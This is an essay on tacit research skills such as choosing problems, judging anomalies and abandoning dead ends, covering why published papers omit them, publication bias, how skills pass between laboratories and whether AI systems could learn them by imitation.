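# Tacit research skills that published science does not record, and whether they can be learned by imitation

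## The four skills and the ways of learning them

Tacit research skills are things a good researcher can do or judge correctly without having put into words how they do it. They include choosing a problem worth years of work, noticing which strange result matters, picking the next experiment, and dropping a line of work that will not produce useful results. Philosophers have written about such skills since the 1940s, and sociologists have studied how they spread between laboratories since the 1970s. More recently, they have started to matter to people who build artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom want to train systems that do research. Scientific papers are the main public record of research, but they mostly report findings and contain much less about how the researchers decided what to do.

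An invented project illustrates the skills. A microbiologist has two years of funding to study a soil bacterium. She could catalogue the genes it switches on in a drought, which would certainly yield a paper, or try to model a whole soil community, which is probably beyond her. She decides instead to ask why one strain survives an antibiotic that kills its relatives. She suspects a molecular pump that pushes the drug out of the cell, so she deletes the gene for the pump and expects the cells to die. The cells die in five flasks but survive in the sixth.

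Contamination is the most likely explanation, and oddities like this turn up in her laboratory most weeks. She usually ignores them, but she pursues this one because the sixth flask had stood over a weekend and its cells had grown very crowded. She could sequence the survivors' genomes, which would take three weeks and most of the month's budget. She could repeat the experiment, which is cheap but would tell her only whether the oddity recurs. Or she could filter the cells out of the old flask and give the leftover fluid to fresh cells together with the drug. If the fresh cells live, something in the fluid protects them; if they die, the explanation probably lies in the surviving cells. She runs this last test, which takes a day, and the fresh cells live. She then spends four months trying to purify the protective substance and loses it at every attempt. She still believes it is there, but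 she stops because a search for mutants that no longer protect their neighbours now looks like a quicker way to the same answer.

Her first decision was problem selection, or which question to spend months or years on. In *Problem Solving*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1957) wrote that an investigator wastes effort and money if the task turns out to be insoluble or too hard for her. Playing safe can waste as much, since mediocre results do not justify the time of gifted people. The investigator therefore has to guess how hard an unknown task will be, compare that with her own ability, and guess whether the answer will be worth the effort and money. Polanyi thought that researchers do this with considerable reliability, though he based that view on general experience, not on a count of projects.

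The sixth flask was an anomaly, a result that contradicts what the researcher expected. Judging an anomaly means deciding whether it is probably an error or probably a clue before doing all the work needed to find out. Choosing the next experiment means picking, from the tests she has the resources to run, the one whose possible results would most change what she believes or does next. The purification had become a dead end, a line of work whose expected value has fallen below that of the best alternative. A dead end in this sense need not be impossible, and she might have isolated the substance with another year of work.

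"Research taste" usually means the ability to judge, before the result comes in, which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. The term fits all four of the microbiologist's decisions, though people often use it only for choosing problems. Each time, she had several reasonable options and no procedure for choosing among them. The decisions differ a good deal in how soon a bad one becomes apparent. The fluid test gave its result in a day. She will need two years to see the results of her choice of question, and even then she will never learn how the drought catalogue would have turned out.

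### Knowing more than one can tell

If a student asked the microbiologist why she stopped at the sixth flask, she would mention the crowding, but she may not know whether that is what caught her eye. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi had explained the mechanism a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which distinguished knowing a thing by attending to it from knowing it by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments. A doctor attends to the disease and relies on signs she may be unable to list. Textbooks list symptoms, but a student has to learn to recognize them at the bedside, under a teacher. The two kinds of knowing can also interfere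 with each other, as when a batsman looks at his bat and loses the stroke.

In one of the experiments Polanyi cited for support, the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock after those syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when the experimenters questioned them. Polanyi suggested that scientists' hunches may rest largely on the same process. This is a large inference, because the subjects learned a fixed pairing and the shock corrected them repeatedly, while nothing corrects a hunch about a two-year project so often or so clearly. The experiment shows that people can act on cues they cannot name, but not how good scientists' hunches are.

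Polanyi made a bolder claim about problems, in a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* that the blog post *more Meno* reproduces. Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains a puzzle about inquiry: either you know what you are looking for, and there is no problem, or you don't, and you cannot expect to find it. Polanyi answered that a researcher has an intimation, which she cannot put into words, of how facts that nobody yet understands fit together. The problem is good if the intimation is true, and original if no one else has it. This seems too quick as a general proof that some knowledge is tacit, because the microbiologist can state her question (why does this strain live?) and can say what would count as an answer without having one. But she would struggle to explain why she expects this question to be worth two years of work and the others not to be, which is the part that matters for choosing a problem.

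"Cannot tell" is also vague. The critical essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises the question of whether it means "never" or only "not at this moment", and Polanyi himself accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. It is safest to define tacit knowledge broadly, as what a person can do or judge but has not put into words, whether or not anyone could. Some of it may therefore be easy to write down.

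Writing it all down might still fail to pass on the skill. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued this in *Knowing How and Knowing That* by distinguishing knowing facts from knowing how to do things. He imagined a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays stupidly, because he fails to see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it.

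If the clever player added a maxim about when to use the others, that maxim would also have to be applied intelligently. Ryle argued that this leads to a regress, because if applying a maxim intelligently always meant consulting another, no intelligent act could ever begin. Likewise, in the laboratory, "follow up surprising results" is useless advice to someone who cannot tell which surprises to follow, and "follow up the ones that look systematic" still leaves them to judge which ones look systematic. Ryle concluded that a scientist is "primarily a knower-how" and only secondarily someone who has found out many facts.

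Ryle did not think know-how was mysterious. He held that one can always state in principle why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that the resulting maxims, which he called "banisters for toddlers", help beginners. But people acquire a method through exercises, with examples to follow and criticism of their attempts. Ryle also distinguished drill, by which a circus seal learns to perform tricks blindly, from training, by which a recruit learns to read maps and judge his own performance. The trained recruit can recognise his mistakes and improve on what his instructors taught him. The distinction matters for learning by copying, because a learner that copies researchers could end up either performing blindly or able to judge and improve its own work.

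Philosophers still dispute the distinction. Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later presidential address with the same main title as Ryle's, questions whether these are two types of knowledge at all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that recent epistemologists have misappropriated Ryle, if not misunderstood him. The example of the chess player doesn't depend on how these disputes are settled, because under any theory of knowledge someone can recite good advice about research and still be bad at it.

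### Why the knowledge stays unwritten

Knowledge can remain tacit for different reasons, and the reason affects what someone has to do to learn it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins explains that it is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. By his account, much of what the early builders of one gas laser knew but hadn't written down was relational. In the invented project, an assistant might fail for weeks to reproduce the sixth flask because nobody had thought to mention the weekend, and asking the right question would solve the problem.

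Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies can do. Polanyi's example of medical percussion fits: the doctor taps the patient's body and interprets what she feels and hears together. A laboratory counterpart would be the steadiness of hand that draws fluid off a layer of cells without disturbing them. Collins holds that science can in principle describe such skills, even when the description is no help to the person performing them. Polanyi had given a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which the rider steers into a curve of radius *r* that depends on the speed *v* and the angle of imbalance α:

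*r* ∝ *v*² / α

No human can ride by calculating this. A robot with much faster reactions might, as Collins has pointed out.

Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins thinks nobody can make explicit, "as far as we can foresee", because it belongs to the life of a society. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who bake and eat bread. Research has a parallel, although Collins does not draw it there. How much evidence the microbiologist needs before her colleagues will accept that a protective substance exists depends on the standard of her field, which shifts as its members argue with one another.

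These kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner because each is learned by spending time with someone who has it. Research taste is probably a mixture of the relational and the collective, with little of the somatic. Part of it consists of reasons that a researcher would give if asked at the right moment. Another part is a sense of what people in the field find interesting or convincing, which nobody could learn in full by interviewing one person.

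*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a serious objection to the scheme, which is that Collins classifies tasks but calls the result a classification of knowledge. If an engineer builds a machine that types, Collins counts typing as less tacit, even though human typists still know where the keys are in the same way as before. This is a real fault in a theory of knowledge, but it matters less when the question is what a machine could learn to do, because that question is about tasks. Collins denies that machines know anything, because they do not share human social life, but he grants that they can do things.

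### What a learner can learn from

A student or a machine in training can learn to do research from the choices researchers make, from other people's judgments of the finished work, or from outcomes.

Imitation learning means training a system to do what demonstrators did in the same situation, with no separate measure of success. For research decisions it needs decision records, which list the options a researcher had, what she knew at the time, and which option she took. If the system is given the six flasks, the weekend and the three tests the microbiologist could run, it gets credit for choosing the fluid test because she chose it. Developers use imitation to train a language model (a program that continues text), first by having it predict the next word across a vast body of human writing, and then by fine-tuning it (training it further) on demonstrations of good responses.

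A community verdict is a judgment that others pass on finished work, such as a journal's decision or a citation count. The counterpart for language models is people's preferences between pairs of responses. Developers use these preferences to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people would like a given response, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well.

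Outcome feedback is information about how a choice turned out, such as whether the fresh cells lived or the substance vanished again at the next purification step. A language model gets it through reinforcement learning on results. The model attempts a task many times, a check such as running its code scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

The three signals can conflict on the same decision. A system that imitates the microbiologist learns to begin the purification because she did. Outcome feedback counts against the purification, at least in this case. Referees and readers probably won't judge it, because the four lost months are unlikely to appear in her paper. A human apprentice gets some of each signal and has a supervisor who can say which to take seriously.

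In AI, the question arises partly from a concern about safety. A system could observe people, infer their goal, and pursue it as effectively as it can, but this would be dangerous if it inferred the goal slightly wrongly. An imitator is supposed to do roughly what a person would have done. Michael Cohen, in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), suggested learning the behaviour of people at a keyboard and running many fast copies of it, which he thought was fairly safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), doubted that systems which learn to predict human text are imitators in the reassuring sense. Some of that text is the results sections of scientific papers, where researchers wrote down what had happened, but a predictor has to work it out in advance. Predicting people can therefore take more ability than being one of them, and nothing in the training forces the system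 to stop at a human level or think in a human way. Even if Cohen is right about safety, how much research such a system could do would depend on which skills it can learn by imitation. A system that had learned the microbiologist's prose and laboratory routine, but not whatever made her stop at the sixth flask, would have thrown the flask away.

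## What a published paper leaves out

Suppose the microbiologist's search for mutants succeeds. Within a year she finds a gene that the bacteria need to protect their neighbours, shows that it codes for an enzyme that leaks out of the cells and destroys the antibiotic, and publishes an accurate paper. A student who reads it carefully will learn how the strain survives and how to check the claim, but very little about the decisions that led to the discovery.

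In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1963), the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the standard format of a scientific paper gives a false picture of the thinking behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of misreporting their facts. In the results section of a typical biology paper, scientists list facts and treat any comment on their significance as bad form, as though they had expected nothing in particular. They wait until the discussion to ask whether the facts mean anything. Medawar thought this format rested on a mistaken theory of science, which he attributed mainly to John Stuart Mill. According to that theory, scientists gather observations without prejudice until a general truth emerges from them.

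Medawar argued that nobody can observe like that, because what people notice depends on what they have noticed before. All experimental work starts from some expectation, which governs the observations a researcher treats as relevant, the methods she picks and the experiments she runs. The living cells in the sixth flask were odd only because the microbiologist expected the drug to kill them.

Medawar admitted to some exaggeration, but he wanted authors to put the discussion first and acknowledge their guesswork. This would restore the researcher's expectation to the paper, but little else. A paper that opened with the microbiologist's belief in a pump could still omit the drought catalogue and the four months of purification. Medawar also held that there is no logically rigorous way to devise hypotheses and left the matter to psychology, so a student could learn from his reformed paper what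 the author had guessed, but not how to guess well.

### From notebook to paper

A published paper leaves out, first of all, the questions the researcher rejected. The microbiologist had reasons for passing over the drought catalogue and the soil community, and a student who wants to learn how to choose problems needs those reasons more than the data. But in her introduction, she cites earlier work on antibiotic resistance and points out a gap in it, as if the gap had been the obvious place to start.

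Published papers also leave out smaller choices. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina spent a year in 1976 and 1977 observing a research group that worked on plant proteins, and drew on the experience in *The Scientist as an Analogical Reasoner*. *New developments in science studies*, her review of this study and five similar ones, describes laboratory work as a long series of selections among alternatives. A choice between a filter and a centrifuge might depend on speed, energy use, access to the machine or the effect on the result. Scientists seemed to make up their criteria as they went along, and often applied a different one at the next step. A group might start a project because it promised to save energy, but never worry about the cost of the chemicals.

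A choice of equipment can also hide a larger decision. In *The Internal Environment of Knowledge Claims* (1988), Knorr-Cetina gives the example of scientists choosing between two electron microscopes. They first compare how sharp the pictures are, how accessible each instrument is and what know-how it requires. They then decide that the real question is what they want to work on in future, since only one of the microscopes would let them explore the structure of their particles. Their paper would name the microscope and perhaps its settings, but a reader could not tell that the choice had involved deciding what the group would work on for the next few years.

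Knorr-Cetina compared scientists' reasoning at the bench with the reasoning in their finished papers, and first drafts with final versions. In her account, a finding may begin as a smell from a reaction or somebody's joke, then become an idea, a set of measurements, a paper, and finally a proven fact. Six studies show that someone who watches the work sees many choices that a reader of the paper misses, but the studies cannot establish how often authors supply a consistent rationale afterwards.

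Papers also almost never document failures and dead ends, according to the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the engineer and physicist Venkatesh Narayanamurti in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*. The four months of purification might get only half a sentence about an unstable substance. The order of events changes too. The microbiologist deleted the pump gene first because she thought the pump explained her result. In the paper, that experiment comes late, as a control that rules out the pump, so her mistaken guess looks like caution.

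Later accounts can make a discovery look tidier than it was. In the early 1930s Hans Krebs and Kurt Henseleit worked out how the liver makes urea, the compound in which many animals get rid of surplus nitrogen. Paigen (1951) opened a thesis with a short history of the subject. Krebs and Henseleit had found that ornithine, an amino acid, acts as a catalyst when slices of liver turn ammonia into urea. Earlier workers had found that among animals an enzyme called arginase occurs only in the livers of those that excrete mainly urea. By "putting these two facts together", in Paigen's words, Krebs and Henseleit arrived at a cycle of reactions. Paigen doesn't say why they tested ornithine on liver slices or what else they had tried, so a student might think the skill lay only in combining the two facts.

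Historians can answer such questions from laboratory notebooks, and Frederic Holmes used them to follow discoveries, including Krebs's, from one experiment to the next. Krebs disliked throwing things away. In a draft of his autobiography, quoted in The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs*, he wrote that he had kept scientific notebooks, many drafts of papers and all his technical letters, but that he kept no diaries except on special occasions. A notebook usually shows what a researcher did and when, which is enough to correct a false order of events. It shows less about what she considered and decided against, because no experiment followed.

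Doubts fade more gradually. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied a Californian laboratory, sorted scientific statements into five types, from speculation to facts that everyone takes for granted. They saw laboratory work largely as an effort to move statements up this scale by removing their qualifications. In the microbiologist's notebook, the sixth flask is "probably contaminated". In her first draft, a secreted factor "may" protect the cells, and in the final abstract an enzyme protects them. She was right to drop the "may", because by then she had the evidence. But someone learning to judge anomalies needs to see the doubt and what removed it. They also need to see the oddities from other weeks that she dismissed, probably correctly, as contamination, which won't appear in any paper.

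Her decision to give up the purification left the least record, because there was no experiment to report. The notebook has no purification runs after a certain day.

These omissions don't make the paper bad. François Jacob, another Nobel laureate, said that writing replaces "a jumble of untidy efforts" with an orderly sequence, in a passage that Quillette's *The Many Faces of Scientific Fraud* (2019) reproduces. That order helps readers who want to know whether the enzyme destroys the drug. *Doing Science, Writing Science*, an article in the philosophy of science, notes that scholars generally agree that what scientists do differs from what they report, but not on what this implies for scientific knowledge. The difference may matter little for checking a claim, but the omissions hurt people who use papers to learn how to do research, a purpose that authors and editors seldom have in mind.

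Scientists can choose to write about their research differently. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, contrast James Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* with the *Nature* paper that announced the structure of DNA. But such memoirs are a poor substitute for records of research decisions, because scientists write them years later and mostly about discoveries that made them famous.

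Marie (2008) warns in *Postgraduate science research skills* that scientists often report their work in a "post-rationalised" form, which leads students to distrust the subjective thinking that new ideas need, or to lose heart when research is slower and messier than they expected. One of her students called herself a slow learner because she was taking a long time to get an experimental set-up right. Marie asked whether it might simply take that long, and the student said "maybe", without conviction.

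### Results that never reach a paper

Many research projects never end in a paper, and they are difficult to count because there is usually no list of them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found a setting where a list exists. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers compete for places, and since 2010 reviewers had accepted about 23% of proposals. Every study in the TESS archive had therefore passed a quality review before anyone knew its result.

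Franco and colleagues could analyse 221 of the 249 studies conducted between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers online, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They graded each result by the researchers' own account of it. A result was strong if it supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise. About 41% of the results were strong, 37% mixed and 22% null.

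Roughly 60% of the strong results had been published, compared with half of the mixed ones and only 20% of the null ones. Most of the unpublished null results never reached an editor, because authors had not written up 65% of all null results. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up, which puts their rate at about 95%. Among results that were written up, about 57% of the null ones and 63% of the strong ones were published (the publication rate divided by the write-up rate). Franco and colleagues likewise found no significant relation between result and publication among the studies that were written up.

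Editors may still be partly responsible, since authors may hold back papers they expect editors to reject. Franco and colleagues looked at 26 detailed emails from researchers who had obtained null results and written no paper. Fifteen believed that null results could not be published, even when they found the result interesting. Nine had made the write-up a lower priority and moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit.

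The situation has since improved, at least in this programme. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined TESS projects that began after the ones in the earlier study. Researchers still tended to leave insignificant results unwritten, but much less than in the previous decade. The newer period coincides with the open science movement, which encourages researchers to register their plans and share their data. The movement may have caused the improvement, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

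Even the older figures probably understate how much is missing from the research record as a whole. Franco and colleagues argue that TESS authors had more reason than most to publish a null result, because getting the data had taken so much effort. Unlike the failed purification, a null result in a well-designed survey is also a finding, since it answers the researcher's question. And a TESS study is counted only after its author has chosen a question and won a place in the programme. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, a working paper on the same programme, Moniz and colleagues point out that outsiders seldom see whether a researcher gets funding for a study or perseveres after a rejection. Researchers choose and drop problems at those stages.

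### Learning from successes only

The missing failures leave a gap in the reader's knowledge and can also lead her to a false conclusion, as some invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose that 50 researchers each try ten lines of work, publish one and abandon nine, leaving 50 published lines and 450 abandoned ones. Suppose also that 80% of the published lines began with a result that surprised the researcher. If those researchers all mention their surprise in their papers, someone who reads all 50 will count 40 such cases and conclude that surprises are a good place to start.

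But suppose that 80% of the abandoned lines, or 360 of them, began with a surprise as well. Then 400 lines began with a surprise and 40 of those succeeded, which is 10%. Another 100 began without one and 10 of those succeeded, which is also 10%. Surprise made no difference at all. The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, where the odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

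odds of success given the feature = overall odds of success × (share of successes with the feature ÷ share of failures with the feature)

From the papers, a reader can estimate the share of successes with the feature. She has no means of estimating the share of failures, and the answer depends on it completely:

| Abandoned lines that began with a surprise | Success rate after a surprise | Success rate without one |
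|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% |

In every row, 80% of the published lines of research began with a surprise, so a reader can't tell from the 50 papers whether surprise is a very good sign, irrelevant or a warning.

This can be fixed without recording every failure. A random sample of 45 abandoned lines of research would give a fair estimate of the missing share, and would be more useful for this purpose than another 500 papers. The sample must be random, or close to it. One in five null results from the early TESS studies was published, but the researchers chose which ones to write up and presumably preferred the more interesting ones.

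A language model that learns about research only from papers is in the same position as this reader. To find out how much that matters, Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model on what worked in some field and another on both what worked and what did not, then giving both the same test. They think the experiment is feasible. The failures would have to come from sources such as laboratory notebooks or the recorded runs of AI agents.

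### Three reasons for silence

Whether anyone can recover what papers omit depends on why it is missing.

Much of what papers leave out is missing because nobody gets credit for writing it down. The TESS researchers whose emails Franco and colleagues classified could all say what had become of their projects, but most saw no benefit in a paper. In *Why science needs to talk about failure*, the science writer Philip Ball blames a research culture that rewards only success. Georgescu and Narayanamurti mention the rationale for a design choice, which would be easy to write down but which nobody bothers to record. They add that laboratories and companies may prefer to keep such knowledge to themselves for an edge over competitors. In Collins's terms this is relational tacit knowledge, and better incentives should bring some of it out. Franco and colleagues suggest high-status journals for null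 results and penalties from funders for grant holders who never write up. The improvement that Moniz and colleagues found suggests that reporting can get better within a decade.

Other material is already in writing, but not in the paper. When Latour and Woolgar observed their laboratory in the 1970s, they found a large notebook at every bench, and technicians who labelled test tubes and pencilled numbers on rats' fur. The offices held drafts and annotated articles, as *writing and laboratories* recounts. Today much of the microbiologist's reasoning would be in messages to her colleagues, slides for the weekly group meeting, and replies to referees who doubted the enzyme. The obstacle here is access. Georgescu and Narayanamurti compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg, with papers, books and patents at the tip and notebooks, manuals, logs and presentations just under the water, where they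 are hard to find and only partly open to outsiders. Even at the tip, they estimate that only about 35% of the publications in one large database are free to read, and that slightly under half are available for training AI when work from publishers with public deals with AI companies is included.

Making every lab notebook public would still not show what else researchers could have done at each step. The microbiologist wrote in her notebook that she gave the leftover fluid to fresh cells. She may not have written that she could have sequenced the survivors instead, because she had no use for the note. In that case, someone would have to ask her about the alternative while she still remembered it.

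A paper also leaves out things a researcher cannot state even when asked. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Has Science Journalism Helped Unmask a "Replication Crisis" in Biomedicine?* observes that a methods section will always omit some details, and that the researcher may be unaware of small features of her own practice on which the result depends. Manual skills are the standard example, but researchers can also be unaware of what shaped their judgments. The microbiologist cannot be sure that she kept the sixth flask because of the crowding. If she gave that reason in her paper, as Medawar would have liked, the paper would be franker but not necessarily more accurate.

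Only the last of these omissions reflects a limit in principle on what writing can convey, and that limit applies to her reasons more than to her choices. She could still write down that she kept the flask, what she knew about it then, and which other odd flasks she threw away that month.

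## How unwritten skill passes between laboratories

A researcher who cannot get what she needs from a paper can visit the people who wrote it. Sociologists have closely followed a few such visits, mostly between physicists trying to get the same apparatus to work. Apparatus is convenient to study because an observer can tell whether the visitor has acquired the skill by seeing whether her apparatus works.

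### Copying a laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories tried to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. The current that energises the gas has to spread evenly through it, but at high pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses of current across the laser instead of along it. The laboratory kept its device secret for two years and announced it early in 1970 as the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser.

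Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were building one: a government defence laboratory that he called Grimbledon, a second government laboratory, and five university departments. He asked each laboratory who else was doing it. He then checked the list against a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, applications for research grants, and papers that cited the original work, and found no other laboratories. Later he interviewed the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

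Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laser was fairly simple, and the equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. There was also plenty to read. Most British scientists first heard of the device from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A formal article followed in June, and papers citing it then appeared at a rate of about thirteen a quarter.

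The laboratories that learned to build an early laser did so through contact with a laboratory that already had one working. Collins mapped twelve transfers of information that had helped someone build the laser. In four, a person moved to another laboratory for a time, and the rest depended on visits and telephone calls. Learning from a go-between who had never built the laser was not enough, even if that person had all the particulars. Collins twice heard of such attempts failing.

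Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of what a visitor could learn. The circuit diagram correctly shows a capacitor (a part that stores electric charge) connected to the laser's top electrode, but circuit diagrams do not show distances. The capacitor is big and heavy, so a builder with only the diagram naturally puts it on the bench. The lead to the electrode is then too long, and the laser doesn't work because the lead's inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) is too high. A builder who has seen a working model makes a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

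Visits often failed too, because the hosts did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how they worked. Another source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, a second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

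Because the universities saw one another as competitors, their laboratories did not cooperate. Hosts would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, and one said that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Friendship helped. One link between laboratories began with somebody who had been best man at a wedding. Written sources failed for at least two reasons. Some builders withheld details, and a member of the original laboratory admitted that articles never contained enough for anyone else to succeed. Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. Collins did not count how many groups tried to work from papers alone, so their failure rate cannot be compared with that of the visitors. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without help.

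### The sapphire that rang too briefly

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes what can pass between scientists during a visit. The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves (faint ripples in space) want mirrors with a high Q because these add less noise. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland had never measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

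To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the ringing fade. Almost any flaw in the set-up lets energy escape through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, which makes Q look too low. The experimenter therefore cannot tell from a low reading alone whether the sapphire or the technique is poor.

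In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another piece. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory over a week and then measured a Q above 100 million, the first that high in the West. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

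Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that can pass by personal contact.

Concealed knowledge consists of tricks that people keep to themselves or that journals have no room for. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that time by accepting a vacuum ten to a hundred times poorer in trial runs and keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement. A published report would probably not mention the vacuum used in trial runs.

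In mismatched salience, two laboratories focus on different variables, so one does not think to mention a detail and the other does not think to ask about it. Glasgow had hung its crystals on suspensions about as long as those a full-sized detector would need. Checkhov kept the thread as short as possible, since a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Russians had published a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take the drawing to be schematic.

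Ostensive knowledge has to be shown, such as how much grease the thread needed where it touched the crystal. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. A book by the Russian group recommended pork fat, but the right amount can't be put into words. A Glasgow physicist attributed one slightly low reading to a lack of grease, because the faint band left on the crystal had looked a little thin to him.

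Knowledge is unrecognised when an expert does something without realising that it matters and a visitor copies the habit. Collins puts greasing threads partly in this category. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, found that only some of them had the right skin for it, and then recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

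People acquire uncognised knowledge through apprenticeship and use it without knowing how, much as native speakers use grammar. Collins found none of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared a broad language of science. The sapphire case therefore gives no evidence about the kind of knowledge he thought hardest to write down, which is an important gap.

The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that they had learned patience above all. They used to accept a value of Q when several runs in a morning agreed, but Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes to the set-up, before he believed it. They also learned to trust him. They stayed confident in the Russian results through months of failure and the mix-up over the sapphire, even though they had never seen a high value measured. They turned out to be right, but they would have lost just as much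 time trusting an honest group that was mistaken.

Collins suggested that scientific papers report how many months and runs the first success took, and how many runs a success takes now. A reader who knew that the first success had taken 165 runs (Collins's invented figure) would not give up after 20.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if skill passes mainly through contact with people who practise it, it can also disappear when they stop. If a generation of practitioners retires without training successors, part of the skill is lost even though the documents survive, and later workers have to reinvent it.

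### Expert talk without the work

While studying gravitational-wave physicists, Collins began to talk physics with them, though he could not do the calculations, contribute to their papers or help build the apparatus. He called this ability interactional expertise, to distinguish it from the contributory expertise of people who do the work.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reproduce part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Barish claimed that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to nearly the level LIGO needed, and that the full machine would gain the rest by being a hundred times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the light inside the instrument and which LIGO was going to need. It had not. Collins then asked whether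 power recycling could add noise of its own. "Of course," said Barish, though he thought such noise would be a tedious technical matter, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins relied partly on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he still had to see which question to ask next.

He later put this ability to the test. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered. Nine more physicists then received both sets of answers and had to say which was Collins's. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven could not tell and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. A news report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same figures.

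The rules favored him. Collins and Evans explain that they banned mathematical and personal questions, edited out obvious signs of style, and told the judges to concentrate on the substance. It was also a single game that compared him with only one physicist, and he had spent nearly a decade among these people.

Collins ran a more elaborate version in 2015. Nine people answered eight new questions, and the markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the highest possible total was 32. The table shows the average totals from two of the marker groups.

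| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists from outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Three astronomers or astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists scored little better than the social scientists, even though they work in physics and one of them had heard seminars and sat on committees about gravitational waves. They had learned much less of the field's language from doing related work than Collins had from years of conversation. The outside markers could hardly tell anyone apart, so fluent wrong answers would probably have satisfied them.

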